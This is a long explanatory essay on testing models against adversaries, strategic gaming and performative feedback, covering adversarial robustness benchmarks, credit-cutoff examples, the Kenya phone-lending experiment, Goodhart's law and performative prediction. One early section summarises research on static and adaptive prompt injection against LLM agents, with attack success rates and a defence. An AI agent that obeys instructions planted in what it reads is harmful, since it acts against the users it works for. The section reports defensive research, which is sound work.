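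RobustBench's maintainers rank each model by the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated for it, and invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. They exclude designs that tend to hinder gradient attacks, such as those that use randomness, unless the designs come with a proof. But they concede that adaptive evaluations "cannot be standardized by definition". It seems best to report results from both a fixed set of attacks, which allows a fair comparison between models, and adaptive attacks, which better show what an opponent could do to a particular model.

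### Static and adaptive attacks on AI agents

The same gap appears in language models that act as agents, reading web pages and emails and using software on a person's behalf. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in what the agent reads, hoping that the agent will obey them. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven defences against static attacks, whose wording is fixed in advance, and against adaptive ones, which revise their wording after seeing how the defended agent responds.

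On Qwen3-4B, a small model, the strongest static attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, while the strongest adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. On a second model, the average was 11.5 points higher with adaptive attacks than with static ones.

These figures probably overstate the effect of adaptation. The static attacks ran on 420 test cases. The adaptive attacks cost much more to run and used only 40. The researchers picked those 40 from cases in which the undefended model had already fallen for a static attack, so some of the rise could come from that selection. Running the static attacks on the same 40 cases would separate the two effects, although a 50% success rate on 40 cases has a margin of error of about 15 points.

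The direction of the result is easier to believe than its size, because it matches what happened to the image defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) had also found that adaptive attacks can defeat language-model defences that look strong in fixed tests.

He, Wang and colleagues also built a defence that checks whether each action follows from the user's original request. It kept the success rates of all six adaptive attacks below 10%. That is a good result, but another attack might succeed more often, so it too is only an upper bound on the defence's robustness.

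### The easiest targets

Under adversarial risk, the adversary chooses how to change each input, but not which input to change. The expectation weights inputs by how often they occur naturally, so adversarial risk can be low even when a rare kind of input is easy to attack. Filter A similarly had a low overall error rate despite its trouble with forged invoices.

Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, looked for weak spots of this kind by planting them. To make the canaries, they picked CIFAR-10 training images that an earlier model could not easily distinguish from another category, and gave each the label of that category. They then trained a network with a standard defence and checked which false labels it had learned. For each of those canaries, they searched for a small change to the image that would make the network return the original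 label.

When canaries made up 1% of the data in adversarial training, attacks on ordinary images succeeded 36.82% of the time, while 91.10% of the learned canaries flipped back. Most of them flipped with no more than half of the permitted change. Robust accuracy on the normal test set did not reveal this, since it was 51.31%, compared with 49.43% for a network trained without canaries. Two other defences had similar robust accuracies, but 88.59% and 64.29% of their learned canaries flipped back.

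The 91.10% recovery rate is hard to compare directly with 36.82%, because it does not estimate how often an attacker would succeed against naturally weak images. A canary is, for example, a photograph of a cat that the network has learned to call a dog, despite all the correctly labelled cats in its training data. It is unsurprising that a small change to the image restores the correct label, but a real attacker wants to cause an error. The rate also excludes the third of the canaries whose false labels the network never learned.

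The audit shows that protection can vary enormously between inputs while the average hardly changes. Certified protection varied too. Randomized smoothing certifies a prediction by classifying many noisy copies of the input, and the average distance it certified as safe was 0.449 around ordinary images and 0.061 around canaries. No attack succeeded within a certified distance.

### Attackers who make large changes

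Justin Gilmer and colleagues objected in 2018 that real attackers are not confined to small changes. A spammer needs a message to get through and do its job, whether or not it resembles an earlier email. Carlini and colleagues accept that the usual limits on pixel changes match real threats poorly, but defend them as precise enough to allow careful work. They also argue that a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too.

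Their argument is sound when the realistic attacker can make all the small changes and others too, because enlarging the set of permitted changes cannot lower the adversarial risk. It fails when the attacker has no direct control over the model's inputs. For example, somebody who can only put a sticker on a road sign cannot set each pixel in a car's camera image. In either case, passing the test against small changes is little evidence of robustness to large ones.

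Some attackers do fit the definition well. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, mention advertisers who alter a few pixels to get past ad blockers. The changes have to be small because people still need to see the advertisement. But Kang and colleagues agree with Gilmer's objection in general, and they measured how well training a model against one kind of attack protects it against others.

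Researchers trained 48 networks on a 100-category subset of ImageNet and tested them with attacks that included artificial fog, snow and warping, which an algorithm adjusted to do the most damage. A score of 100 means a network does as well against an attack as the best networks trained on that attack. Ordinary training scored 14.0 on average across six unforeseen attacks. Adversarial training with changes limited to 4 levels per pixel raised this to 42.3. Raising the limit to 32 increased the score against the attack used in training from 72.1 to 88.1, but lowered the score against unforeseen attacks to 31.8. Training against small changes thus gave some general protection, but allowing larger changes made the networks too specialised.

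Adversarial training can also protect a model against almost nothing but the attack it trained on. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position Paper*, cite a model with 66.65% accuracy against that attack and 0.76% against one that slightly warps the image. The protection may not extend to accidental changes either. In an example by Croce and colleagues, an ordinary network labelled 74.4% of heavily fogged photographs correctly, while three robust ones labelled between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case, though, because adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of corruption.

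One response is to test against several kinds of attack, but the tester must then decide how to combine the results. For the model that Dai and colleagues cite, accuracy averaged over the two attacks is 33.7%, but it is at most 0.76% if the attacker can pick whichever attack works on each image. The average would make sense if the two kinds of change occurred naturally and equally often. The second figure is the relevant one against an opponent who knows both attacks, and an opponent who can apply both changes to the same image may push accuracy lower still.

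No list of attacks can include the ones nobody has thought of. Kang and colleagues ask builders not to train on their six attacks, because the attacks would then no longer be unforeseen and the test would lose its value. Dai and colleagues propose treating robustness as something a defender has to maintain. In their version, both sides learn of new attacks over time, and the defender updates the model while trying to keep its protection against the old ones. A test should then also measure how quickly the defender can recover, which no single accuracy score can capture.

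A threat model can also limit the attacker by what the attack must preserve instead of by distance. For a forged invoice, the number of altered characters is a poor guide to whether an attack is feasible, because changing one digit of the account number ruins the forgery, while rewriting the whole covering message may leave it just as profitable.

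## Opponents with their own goals and costs

A tester can describe what an attack must preserve by putting a price on each change, as Dalvi and colleagues did for spam. When Hardt and colleagues tested their methods on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, they set prices that roughly matched the revenue a spammer would lose by changing each attribute. Removing a link to malware, for instance, is expensive because the message then loses its purpose. A tester who knows the prices doesn't have to pick a distance ε, because an opponent will make a change only if it earns more than it costs. Prices also work for opponents who aren't trying to make the model fail, such as applicants who just want a loan.

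### Risk after people respond

Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects can change their own features. In Hardt and colleagues' version, the decision-maker publishes a classifier f. A person with features x sees it and may switch to features x′ at a cost c(x, x′). The person's best response, Δ(x), is the x′ that maximizes

value to the person of the decision f(x′) − c(x, x′).

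The model's strategic risk is its expected loss after everyone has responded:

strategic risk of f = E[loss(f(Δ(X)), Y)],

where Y is still the right answer for the person's original features. It is a special case of performative risk, in which the data change because people pursue their own goals.

Adversarial risk has the same form, except that an adversary picks the x′ that harms the model most. If the adversary can make any change that the person could make, adversarial risk is at least as high as strategic risk, because the person's own choice is among the adversary's options. It can be much higher, because people who deserve approval also want it, and their efforts to get it can correct the model's errors.

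### Raising a cutoff from 600 to 650

Suppose a lender approves credit scores of 600 and above. Approval is worth $100 to each applicant, and each faked point costs $2. An applicant can afford up to 50 faked points, so everyone from 550 up passes. (Someone at exactly 550 would spend $100 to gain $100. Hardt and colleagues assume that such a person stays put. This example follows Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, who assume that the person moves.)

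Let the lender have 400 applicants:

| Original score | Applicants | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| 500–549 | 100 | 20 |
| 550–599 | 100 | 40 |
| 600–649 | 100 | 70 |
| 650–699 | 100 | 90 |

If all the scores were honest, a cutoff of 600 would reject 60 people who would repay and approve 40 who would not, an error rate of 25%. Once applicants respond by buying points, the lender also approves the 550–599 band, and the error rate rises to 30%. Raising the cutoff to 650 brings the error rate back to 25%, because applicants who start at 600 or above buy the points they need and those below 600 can't afford to. But the honest applicants between 600 and 649, who used to pass for free, now have to pay between $2 and $100 each.

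The two cutoffs compare differently under the other definitions of risk:

| Cutoff | Error on honest scores | Error after applicants respond | Error with a zero-sum adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 25% | 30% | 40% |
| 650 | 35% | 25% | 42.5% |

A lender would choose a cutoff of 600 if it used either an ordinary held-out test on honest scores or adversarial risk. The adversary in the last column can buy up to 50 points for any applicant, but it raises only the scores of people who will default, so a higher cutoff mostly rejects people who would repay. Preparing for this adversary would lead the lender to the worse cutoff, because real applicants who would repay also buy points when they need them.

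### When some people can fake more cheaply

The remedy worked because a faked point cost everyone the same amount. Suppose instead that it costs half of the people in each band $1 and the other half $4, whether or not they would repay, and that scores and repayment are evenly spread within each band. With a cutoff of 650, people in the first group can pass if they start at 550 or above, while those in the second must start at 625 or above. An applicant in the first group who starts at 560 can therefore get a loan, while one in the second group who starts at 610 cannot.

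To restore the original sorting, the lender would need a cutoff of 700 for the first group and 625 for the second, but it can't tell who is in which group. The best single cutoff is still 650, which gets 30% of decisions wrong. This error rate is no better than when everyone paid $2 and the lender ignored the problem.

Differences in how easily people can manipulate a model can also help it, if the people it should favour find manipulation easier. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) simulated this case and its opposite with an ordinary linear regression in the appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. When the people it should favour found manipulation easier, people's responses to the rule lowered its squared error from 24.6 to 20.5. When they found it harder, the error rose to 80.1. A rule trained to anticipate these responses had lower errors in both cases, 10.4 and 29.5.

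### The Kenya experiment

Digital lenders in Kenya decide whom to lend to from data on how applicants use their phones. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) mention a swindler who studied one lender's approvals for months, using 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished. To test rules that anticipate manipulation, they built an app that imitates these lenders and put it on the phones of 1,557 people in Nairobi. It recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as calls, texts and battery levels. Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people according to a prediction of some characteristic, such as income.

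They first measured the cost of manipulation. In some weeks the app asked participants to change nothing, which revealed their natural behaviour. In others it paid a random amount for a single behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. Their model assumes that the cost of changing a behaviour grows with the square of the change. If a change of d units costs ½kd² and each unit earns b, the best choice is d = b/k. The researchers set b and observed d, so they could calculate k.

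Measuring money in cents, they estimated k at 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call. A typical participant paid one cent per text or call would therefore send about 29 extra texts a week but make only two extra calls. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

The researchers then trained two kinds of rule, each with at most three features. The standard kind used LASSO, a form of linear regression that drops weak predictors. Its income rule added 0.625 cents for each call made and 0.065 for each text received, and subtracted 0.395 for each text sent. For the strategy-robust kind, the researchers chose weights to minimize the error expected after people had responded to the rule. Its income rule added 0.542 cents for each call, and subtracted only 0.107 for each text sent and 0.121 for each text in the evening.

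The researchers randomly assigned participants to different rules, and to secrecy or disclosure. Under secrecy, participants saw only an offer, such as up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as high earners. Under disclosure, they also saw the formula and a calculator that showed how much they would earn for different behaviour. The researchers scored each rule by its root mean squared error in dollars, which measures how far its payments were from what each person should have received based on their actual characteristic.

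For the 2026 appendix, Björkegren and colleagues re-estimated the income rules with their final cost figures. These versions never ran on anyone's phone, so their errors are predictions. The model predicts that disclosure would raise the standard rule's error from $3.572 to $3.876, and the robust rule's only from $3.584 to $3.591. The robust rule's predicted error is therefore about a cent higher than the standard rule's under secrecy, but over 28 cents lower under disclosure.

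The rules that did run on phones differed slightly, and for these the appendix has both predictions and measurements:

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Income, disclosed, predicted | $3.702 | $3.591 |
| Income, disclosed, measured | $3.675 | $3.484 |
| Income, secret, measured | $3.549 | $3.525 |
| All characteristics, disclosed, predicted | $7.805 | $4.025 |
| All characteristics, disclosed, measured | $4.641 | $4.130 |
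| All characteristics, secret, measured | $3.780 | $3.710 |

The measured income result is weak evidence. Under disclosure, it is based on 90 participant-weeks for the standard rule and 74 for the robust one, and the 19-cent difference between them could easily be chance (p = 0.495). Phone use also explained only about 3% of the variation in income. By a rough calculation, paying everyone the same amount would have given an error of about $3.60.

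The result is much stronger for all characteristics, which include marital status and scores on a reasoning test. The robust rules' error under disclosure was 51 cents, or 11%, lower (p = 0.021). However, the researchers picked characteristics partly because the two methods gave different rules for them, so the advantage would probably be smaller for characteristics picked at random.

Disclosure raised error by 23% for the standard rules and 11% for the robust rules. Björkegren and colleagues report a smaller increase from disclosure, 9.3%, for someone who switches to robust rules at the same time, but that figure compares disclosed robust rules with secret standard ones.

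The model overestimated the harm to the standard rules, predicting an error of $7.81 where the experiment found $4.64, but its prediction for the robust rules was close. Björkegren and colleagues infer that the method works by avoiding rules that encourage manipulation, and doesn't need to predict exactly how much manipulation will occur.

A simpler defence is to ignore behaviours that are easy to fake. For income, the model predicts an error of $3.602 for a standard rule that uses only the half of behaviours that are hardest to change, barely worse than the robust rule. For the reasoning test, the same restriction gives an error of $4.991, slightly worse than disclosing the unrestricted standard rule ($4.988), because the restricted rule loses useful information.

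### Costs known only roughly

Hardt and colleagues assume that the decision-maker knows the cost function, but few lenders could run an experiment like this to measure it. To see how much that matters, Björkegren and colleagues asked 158 online workers and 13 experts to guess how Kenyans would respond to the payments. Respondents generally thought that behaviour was easier to change than it was, and the correlation between guessed and measured costs was only 0.30. Even so, an income rule based on the guesses had a predicted error of $3.644 under disclosure, achieving about four fifths of the improvement from $3.876 to $3.591. For the reasoning test, the guesses made no useful difference.

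Rough cost estimates were also good enough in the Apontador study, where Hardt and colleagues found that their classifier beat a standard one even when the assumed costs were substantially wrong and there was only a little gaming.

Levanon and Rosenfeld (2021), in *Strategic Classification Made Practical*, suggest listing the plausible cost functions and training for the worst of them, which amounts to an uncertainty set for costs. Suppose the lender knew that every applicant paid the same price per point, between $1 and $4, but didn't know the exact price. If scores were evenly spread, a cutoff of 650 would keep the lender's error rate at or below 30%, and no other cutoff could guarantee a rate that low.

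The best rule can be hard to compute even when the costs are known. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for separable costs, where the cost of a move is a value that depends only on where a person ends up minus a value that depends only on where they started. Points at $2 each are an example. For cost functions in general, they prove that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

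### Applicants who respond badly or not at all

People can only respond well to a rule they understand. In Kenya, when the rules were secret, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went against the direction the rule rewarded. When the rules were disclosed, 75% went in the rewarded direction. Only 17% were both in that direction and statistically significant, so the response was far from perfect even when people had a formula and a calculator.

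Overestimating how much applicants game the score can do as much harm as ignoring gaming. If a fraction g of applicants fake points, the lender's error rate is 25 + 5g percent with a cutoff of 600 and 35 − 10g percent with a cutoff of 650. The higher cutoff is better only if more than two thirds of applicants game the score. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest raising a cutoff gradually as people learn to game it. They mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to share tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations.

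### Faked points and earned points

Strategic risk holds Y fixed, so it treats every response as fake. Hardt and colleagues illustrate this with a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in their homes, because that number predicts success. Parents can respond by filling an attic with unread books. But children who read the books might become better pupils.

The lender also can't tell from scores alone whether applicants have faked their extra points or become more likely to repay. Suppose the applicants in the 550–599 band reach 600 by paying off debts, and afterwards repay as reliably as people who started in the band above. Their scores are the same as if they had faked the points, but the lender's error rate is 22.5% instead of 30%. The lender learns which happened only when it sees who repays, so a test of the cutoff needs outcomes recorded after people have responded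 to it. The Kenya experiment avoided this problem because a week of extra calls doesn't change anyone's income.

A designer can encourage improvement by using features that help cause the outcome. In *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, an earlier version of the Kenya paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023) give the example of an exam that makes students study. They note that restricting a rule to such features can make its predictions less accurate. A school might accept this because it wants its pupils to learn, but a lender that only wants to predict defaults has less reason to.

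### Who leads and who follows

In all of these examples the decision-maker moves first. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the order depends on who adapts faster. If a firm retrains its spam filter every couple of hours and spammers revise their messages once a week, a spammer gains little by beating the current filter. The message has to get past the filter that the firm will build in response to it, so the spammer now moves first. Ride-share drivers have also moved first, by logging off together until the app raised fares and then coming back.

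Zrnic and colleagues describe a linear regression in which a firm and the people it makes predictions about both gain when the firm gives up the first move. People can shift their features by up to a distance B to raise their predicted outcomes. Suppose B is 2 and the true weight on the features is 1. If the firm moves first, it protects itself by cutting the weight to 0.2, and people shift by the full 2. Manipulation then adds 0.4 to the firm's loss and 0.4 to people's predicted outcomes.

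If people move first, they have to allow for the firm trusting the features less after a larger shift. After a shift of m, the firm's best weight is 1/(1 + m²), so people gain m/(1 + m²), which is largest at m = 1. They therefore stop halfway and gain 0.5, while the firm's loss rises by only 0.25.

This result depends heavily on a simplified setup in which everyone shifts by the same amount and the regression has no constant term. With a constant term, the firm could subtract the shift and lose nothing. Zrnic and colleagues also prove that neither side does worse when people lead in a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. In that setup only people with the unfavourable label shift, so a constant term couldn't undo the shift. In general, though, either side may prefer to lead or to follow.

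People can lead only if their actions change the model. A large spammer or a group of coordinated drivers can do this, but one loan applicant among thousands can't influence the next cutoff and might as well respond to the current one.

The decision-maker can lead only if it will stick to its rule. Frankel and Kartik, in *Improving Information*, contrast designers that can commit to a rule, such as a search engine or a government programme, with competitive markets such as lending. A designer that commits gives manipulable data less weight, which reduces manipulation, although once people have responded it would do better to increase the weight again. In a competitive market, no single lender can keep the weight low, because the market settles on the allocation that is best given the data.

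### Who pays for a stricter cutoff

The higher cutoff restored the lender's accuracy but hurt honest applicants. Milli and colleagues measure this harm by the social burden, the average cost that people who deserve approval would have to pay to get it, whether or not they would choose to pay. In the lender example, with scores evenly spread, the burden rises from $23 at a cutoff of 600 to $66.50 at 650. They prove that when better prospects always cost more to reach, any rule that is more accurate after people respond than the best rule for honest data also imposes a higher burden.

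The burden can be heavier for some groups than for others. If a second group had the same scores but paid $4 for each point instead of $2, its burden would be double, and the gap between the groups would grow from $23 to $66.50 as the cutoff rose. The gap can widen even when everyone pays the same price. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Raising the cutoff therefore burdens creditworthy Black borrowers more. The size of the difference depends on the price of a point, which the study assumed rather than measured.

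Milli and colleagues recommend a compromise between the two extremes rather than ignoring gaming altogether. An aid agency that ignores gaming after a disaster will give some of its limited supplies to people who don't need them. For the lender, a cutoff of 625 would give an error rate of 27.5% and a social burden of about $41.

Levanon and Rosenfeld are more optimistic, because the lender and its applicants are not in a zero-sum game. They add a term to the training objective that rewards outcomes that are good for applicants, such as being able to reverse a rejection with reasonable effort. They report large social benefits with only a small loss of accuracy.

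They also point out that a decision-maker can sometimes change the cost of gaming. A bank whose score counts credit cards can make its own cards harder to get. If a faked point cost the lender's applicants $10, only those from 590 up could reach a cutoff of 600. The error rate would be 26%, and nobody who started at 600 or above would have to pay. But the social burden would be $115, five times the burden at $2 a point, because it includes what creditworthy people below 600 would have to spend on faking. It seems odd to count the higher cost of faking as a harm to them, unless the same measures also make it harder to earn points honestly.

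## When using a model changes its test data

The lender's data changed because applicants altered their scores to get loans. Economists noticed in the 1970s that relationships in data can also break down when a government starts to rely on them.

### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply, hoping to control inflation. Each bank tended to target whichever measure of money had followed national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart (2018), in *Goodhart's law*, recalls that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that banks had chosen as targets. He had proposed a law at a 1975 conference in Sydney that any statistical relationship found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He intended it as a joke and had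 only limited observations to support it.

Selection could explain some of what he saw, because a bank that picks the steadiest of several past relationships has probably picked one that was partly lucky, like the analyst who kept the coin-flip classifiers that did best on the held-out set. But Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, points out that the law is about real regularities, which depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

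Most people know Goodhart's law in Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her wording is broader than Goodhart's because it covers any measure, such as an exam score, and not just a relationship used for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) notes that people now use the term for several distinct failures that occur when someone optimizes a metric too hard.

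The Lucas critique describes a more specific mechanism. Economists used to fit equations to past data and then use them to simulate different policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas (1976) objected that these equations summarise people's decisions. The best decision depends on what people expect, and their expectations depend on policy. He concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

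In one of his examples, sellers see their own prices rise but can't tell at first whether all prices are rising, so they produce more when inflation is higher than they expected. If inflation has averaged 2%, the records will show higher output in the years when it reached 4%. But a government that aims for 4% every year will get no lasting gain in output, because sellers will come to expect 4%.

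Lucas thought that if a government announces its policy rule and people understand it, an economist may be able to estimate how behaviour depends on the rule. Goodhart's law lets us predict only that a relationship will tend to fail, not how. Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of Lucas's argument but is somewhat more general, because officials may change their own behaviour too, for instance by overlooking manipulation so that they can report hitting the target.

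Lucas also accepted that the models of his day forecast the next few quarters well, but denied that their accuracy was any evidence about which policy to choose, because the forecasts were for an economy that had adapted to the existing policy. A held-out test has the same limitation when the data depend on the model in use.

### Risk on the data a model produces

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built this dependence into the definition of risk. Let θ stand for a model's adjustable numbers. The distribution map D gives, for each θ, the distribution D(θ) of the data that appear after someone deploys that model. The model's performative risk is its expected loss on those data:

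PR(θ) = E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Changing θ therefore changes both the predictions and the cases they apply to, as in the special case of strategic risk.

Using a model can change its test data even when nobody is gaming it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that recommends the fastest route out of a concert. If enough drivers take that route, it jams, though none of them meant to make the app wrong. A bank that charges more interest to borrowers it considers risky makes them more likely to default, which can make its forecasts come true. Some American school districts predict which pupils will fail to graduate so that they can help them. When the help works, the pupil graduates, and an accuracy test counts the prediction as an error.

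There are two ways to define a good model in this setting. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all available models. A performatively stable model has the lowest risk of all available models on the data it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model.

### Two coins that respond to forecasts

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends on a feature and on the forecast. Suppose there are two kinds of coin. Before anyone publishes a forecast, the first kind lands heads 70% of the time and the second 30%. A forecaster announces a chance of 0.5 + θ for the first kind and 0.5 − θ for the second. Publishing the forecast changes the first kind's true chance to

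0.5 + μ + εθ,

where μ = 0.2 is the original bias and ε is the strength of the response. The second kind changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0.

On data from before publication, the best θ is 0.2, and its expected error is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.210. If the forecast is self-fulfilling, with ε = 0.1, announcing 70% raises the true chance to 72%. A more biased coin is easier to predict, so the error falls to 0.202. If the forecast is self-defeating, with ε = −0.1, the chance falls to 68% and the error rises to 0.218. Testing on the old data therefore overstates the error of the self-fulfilling forecast and understates the error of the self-defeating one.

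A stable forecast must match the chance it produces, so θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε). The optimal forecast minimizes the performative risk, 0.25 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which gives θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

| | Self-fulfilling, ε = 0.1 | Self-defeating, ε = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary θ | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Stable θ | 0.222 | 0.182 |
| Optimal θ | 0.250 | 0.167 |
| Ordinary model's error before deployment | 0.210 | 0.210 |
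| Ordinary model's error after deployment | 0.202 | 0.218 |
| Stable model's error after deployment | 0.2006 | 0.2169 |
| Optimal model's error after deployment | 0.2000 | 0.2167 |

With 10,000 flips, the standard error of such a score is about 0.002. A tester would probably notice that the ordinary model's error had changed by 0.008, but could not tell the stable model from the optimal one.

The stable forecast of 72.2% comes true after publication, which some economists once thought impossible. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction*). In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed how a published forecast could still come true. Suppose a forecast and its outcome both lie between 0 and 1. The outcome cannot be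 below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so if it varies continuously with the forecast, the two must be equal for at least one forecast.

### When retraining settles down

Most firms respond to changing data by retraining. In the self-fulfilling case, a forecaster who starts with θ = 0.200 and refits after each round gets 0.220, then 0.222, and the gap to the stable value shrinks to a tenth of its size each time. In the self-defeating case, the sequence is 0.200, 0.180, 0.182, which overshoots the stable value slightly before settling.

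For models in general, Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. ε limits how far the data can move, in Wasserstein distance, for each unit of change in the model. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β measures how much the slope of the loss changes when the data move. Each round of retraining multiplies the model's distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is a half, less than a thousandth of the original distance remains after ten rounds.

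The condition limits how much a change in the model can shift the data and, through that shift, change the next model. Without it, each correction may cause a larger shift than the one it was meant to fix. A convex loss that is nearly flat around its minimum is also a problem, because a small shift in the data can move the best model a long way.

### A better model that fails the test

The coins respond only weakly in the table, so stable and optimal forecasts perform almost equally well. If ε = 0.25 instead, the stable forecast for the first kind of coin is 76.7%, and the coin lands heads 76.7% of the time. The forecaster's error is then 0.179, and no other forecast does better on these data.

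A forecast of 90% would have an error of 0.197 on the same data, so it would fail a fresh held-out test. But if the forecaster published it, the true chance would rise to 80% and the error would fall to 0.170, the lowest possible. On the new data, a forecast of 80% would have a lower error than 90%. A forecaster who therefore switched to 80% and kept retraining would drift back to 76.7% and an error of 0.179.

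Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data never contradict the model. Stability is easy to check using only the data that arise under the deployed model, but checking optimality requires knowing what data every other model would have produced. Kehrenberg and colleagues therefore consider the optimum much harder to find. Passing a fresh held-out test, even repeatedly and with a large sample, does not show that the deployed model is the best choice. A firm that wants to compare two models has to deploy both, at least on a trial basis, or know enough about how each would change the data to simulate the effect.

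The firm shouldn't necessarily want the optimum, though. The 90% forecast is wrong by ten points. Its error is low because it makes the coin more predictable, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering, as opposed to learning. A lender could steer by charging risky borrowers so much that they were almost certain to default. Its predictions would become more accurate, but it would lose money and harm the borrowers. Performative risk is a good evaluation target only if the loss function covers the consequences the firm cares about.

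### Stability without a smooth response

Sometimes no stable model exists. Suppose an app forecasts the chance that a road will be clear. Drivers crowd the road when the forecast is above one half, and otherwise they stay away and the road is clear. If the app retrains on the latest outcome, its forecast will alternate forever between 0 and 1 and be completely wrong every time. This is a traffic version of an example that Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, take from the 2020 paper.

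If the app instead retrains on the whole history, its forecasts approach one half while the road alternates between clear and jammed, and its squared error falls from 1 to about 0.25, the lowest possible.

Farina and Perdomo proved a general result of this kind for any online algorithm with low regret, meaning one whose total loss is not much higher than that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. If a firm runs such an algorithm for T rounds and then picks one of the T models at random for each use, the mixture is approximately stable. On average over the possible histories, no other model would beat the mixture on the mixture's data by more than the regret divided by T. This holds for any distribution map, even one that changes abruptly.

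The proof is short because regret and stability rest on almost the same comparison. Regret compares the algorithm's losses with those of a fixed rival on the data that the algorithm's own models produced. Stability requires that no rival would do much better on such data. The two differ only by sampling noise, which averages out even though each model depends on earlier data.

The result requires the firm to randomize, so a lender could give two identical applicants different answers on the same day. But insisting on a single model can make the problem intractable. Farina and Perdomo cite a proof that finding a stable model is PPAD-hard when the data respond too strongly to the model for ordinary retraining to work. Nobody knows how to solve PPAD-hard problems efficiently.

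The mixture may also be far from optimal. It approaches the optimum in the road example, but Farina and Perdomo note that it does not do so in general. The theorem compares the firm's models with rival models on data that the rivals did not produce, so it does not solve the problem of the 90% forecast.

### Signals that survive retraining

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) considers what retraining finds when a model strongly influences the outcomes it predicts. The main example is a video site that predicts how long people will watch each video and prominently displays the ones with the longest predictions. Watch time then depends partly on the video's quality, which is a stable signal because the model can't change it, and partly on the prediction.

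If watch time equals quality plus three times the prediction, all measured relative to the average video, then retraining gives a video with a quality of 1 predictions of 1, 4, 13, 40 and so on without limit. Hardt's remedy is regularization, a penalty on large predictions, though Hardt acknowledges that retraining then recovers the direction of the signal but not its size. With a suitable penalty, the predictions in this example settle at a quarter of quality. The site ranks the videos correctly, but actual watch time is 1.75 times quality, seven times what the model predicts.

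In the same example, the original loss has a stable point where, by Hardt's formula, the model's prediction for a video is minus half of its quality. A model at that point predicts that good videos will do badly. The site then hides them, and they do exactly as badly as predicted. The model would pass every test on the data its use produces while ranking the videos in reverse order of quality.

If only the ranking matters, the site can instead rescale its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that this recovers the stable signal however strong the feedback is, as long as it is positive and equally strong for every video. Suppose 90% of the response comes from the site's own ranking and 10% from quality. If the first predictions were uncorrelated with quality, the correlation would be at least 0.78 after ten rounds and at least 0.98 after 24.

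The ranking becomes less reliable when feedback varies between videos. With the same penalty as before, a video with a quality of 1 and a feedback strength of 3 gets a prediction of 0.25, while one with a quality of 1.1 and a feedback strength of 1 gets only 0.18. The site would favour the worse video because displaying it has more effect.

Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that train partly on text from earlier models. If 10% of each new training set is real text and the rest comes from the latest model, the gap between the model and real language shrinks by a tenth each round. If the developer keeps all the old text and adds to it in the same proportions, halving the gap eventually requires multiplying the total number of rounds by about a thousand. Both calculations assume unlimited data in every round, so they leave out the sampling errors that can build up when models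 learn from each other's output.

### Drift, memory and sudden jumps

The basic framework assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution. This can fail because the world also changes for reasons unrelated to the model. When Lee and Zrnic add such drift to the data, the stable and optimal models change over time, so retraining has to keep up with them.

If at least half of the data never responds to the model, retraining can tolerate twice as strong a response from the rest, because only the part that responds can feed back into the model. But when the outside data drifts, the stable point moves, and Lee and Zrnic's bound on the total excess loss grows with the distance it moves. Retraining on the latest data works well when the outside world changes slowly and badly when it changes unpredictably.

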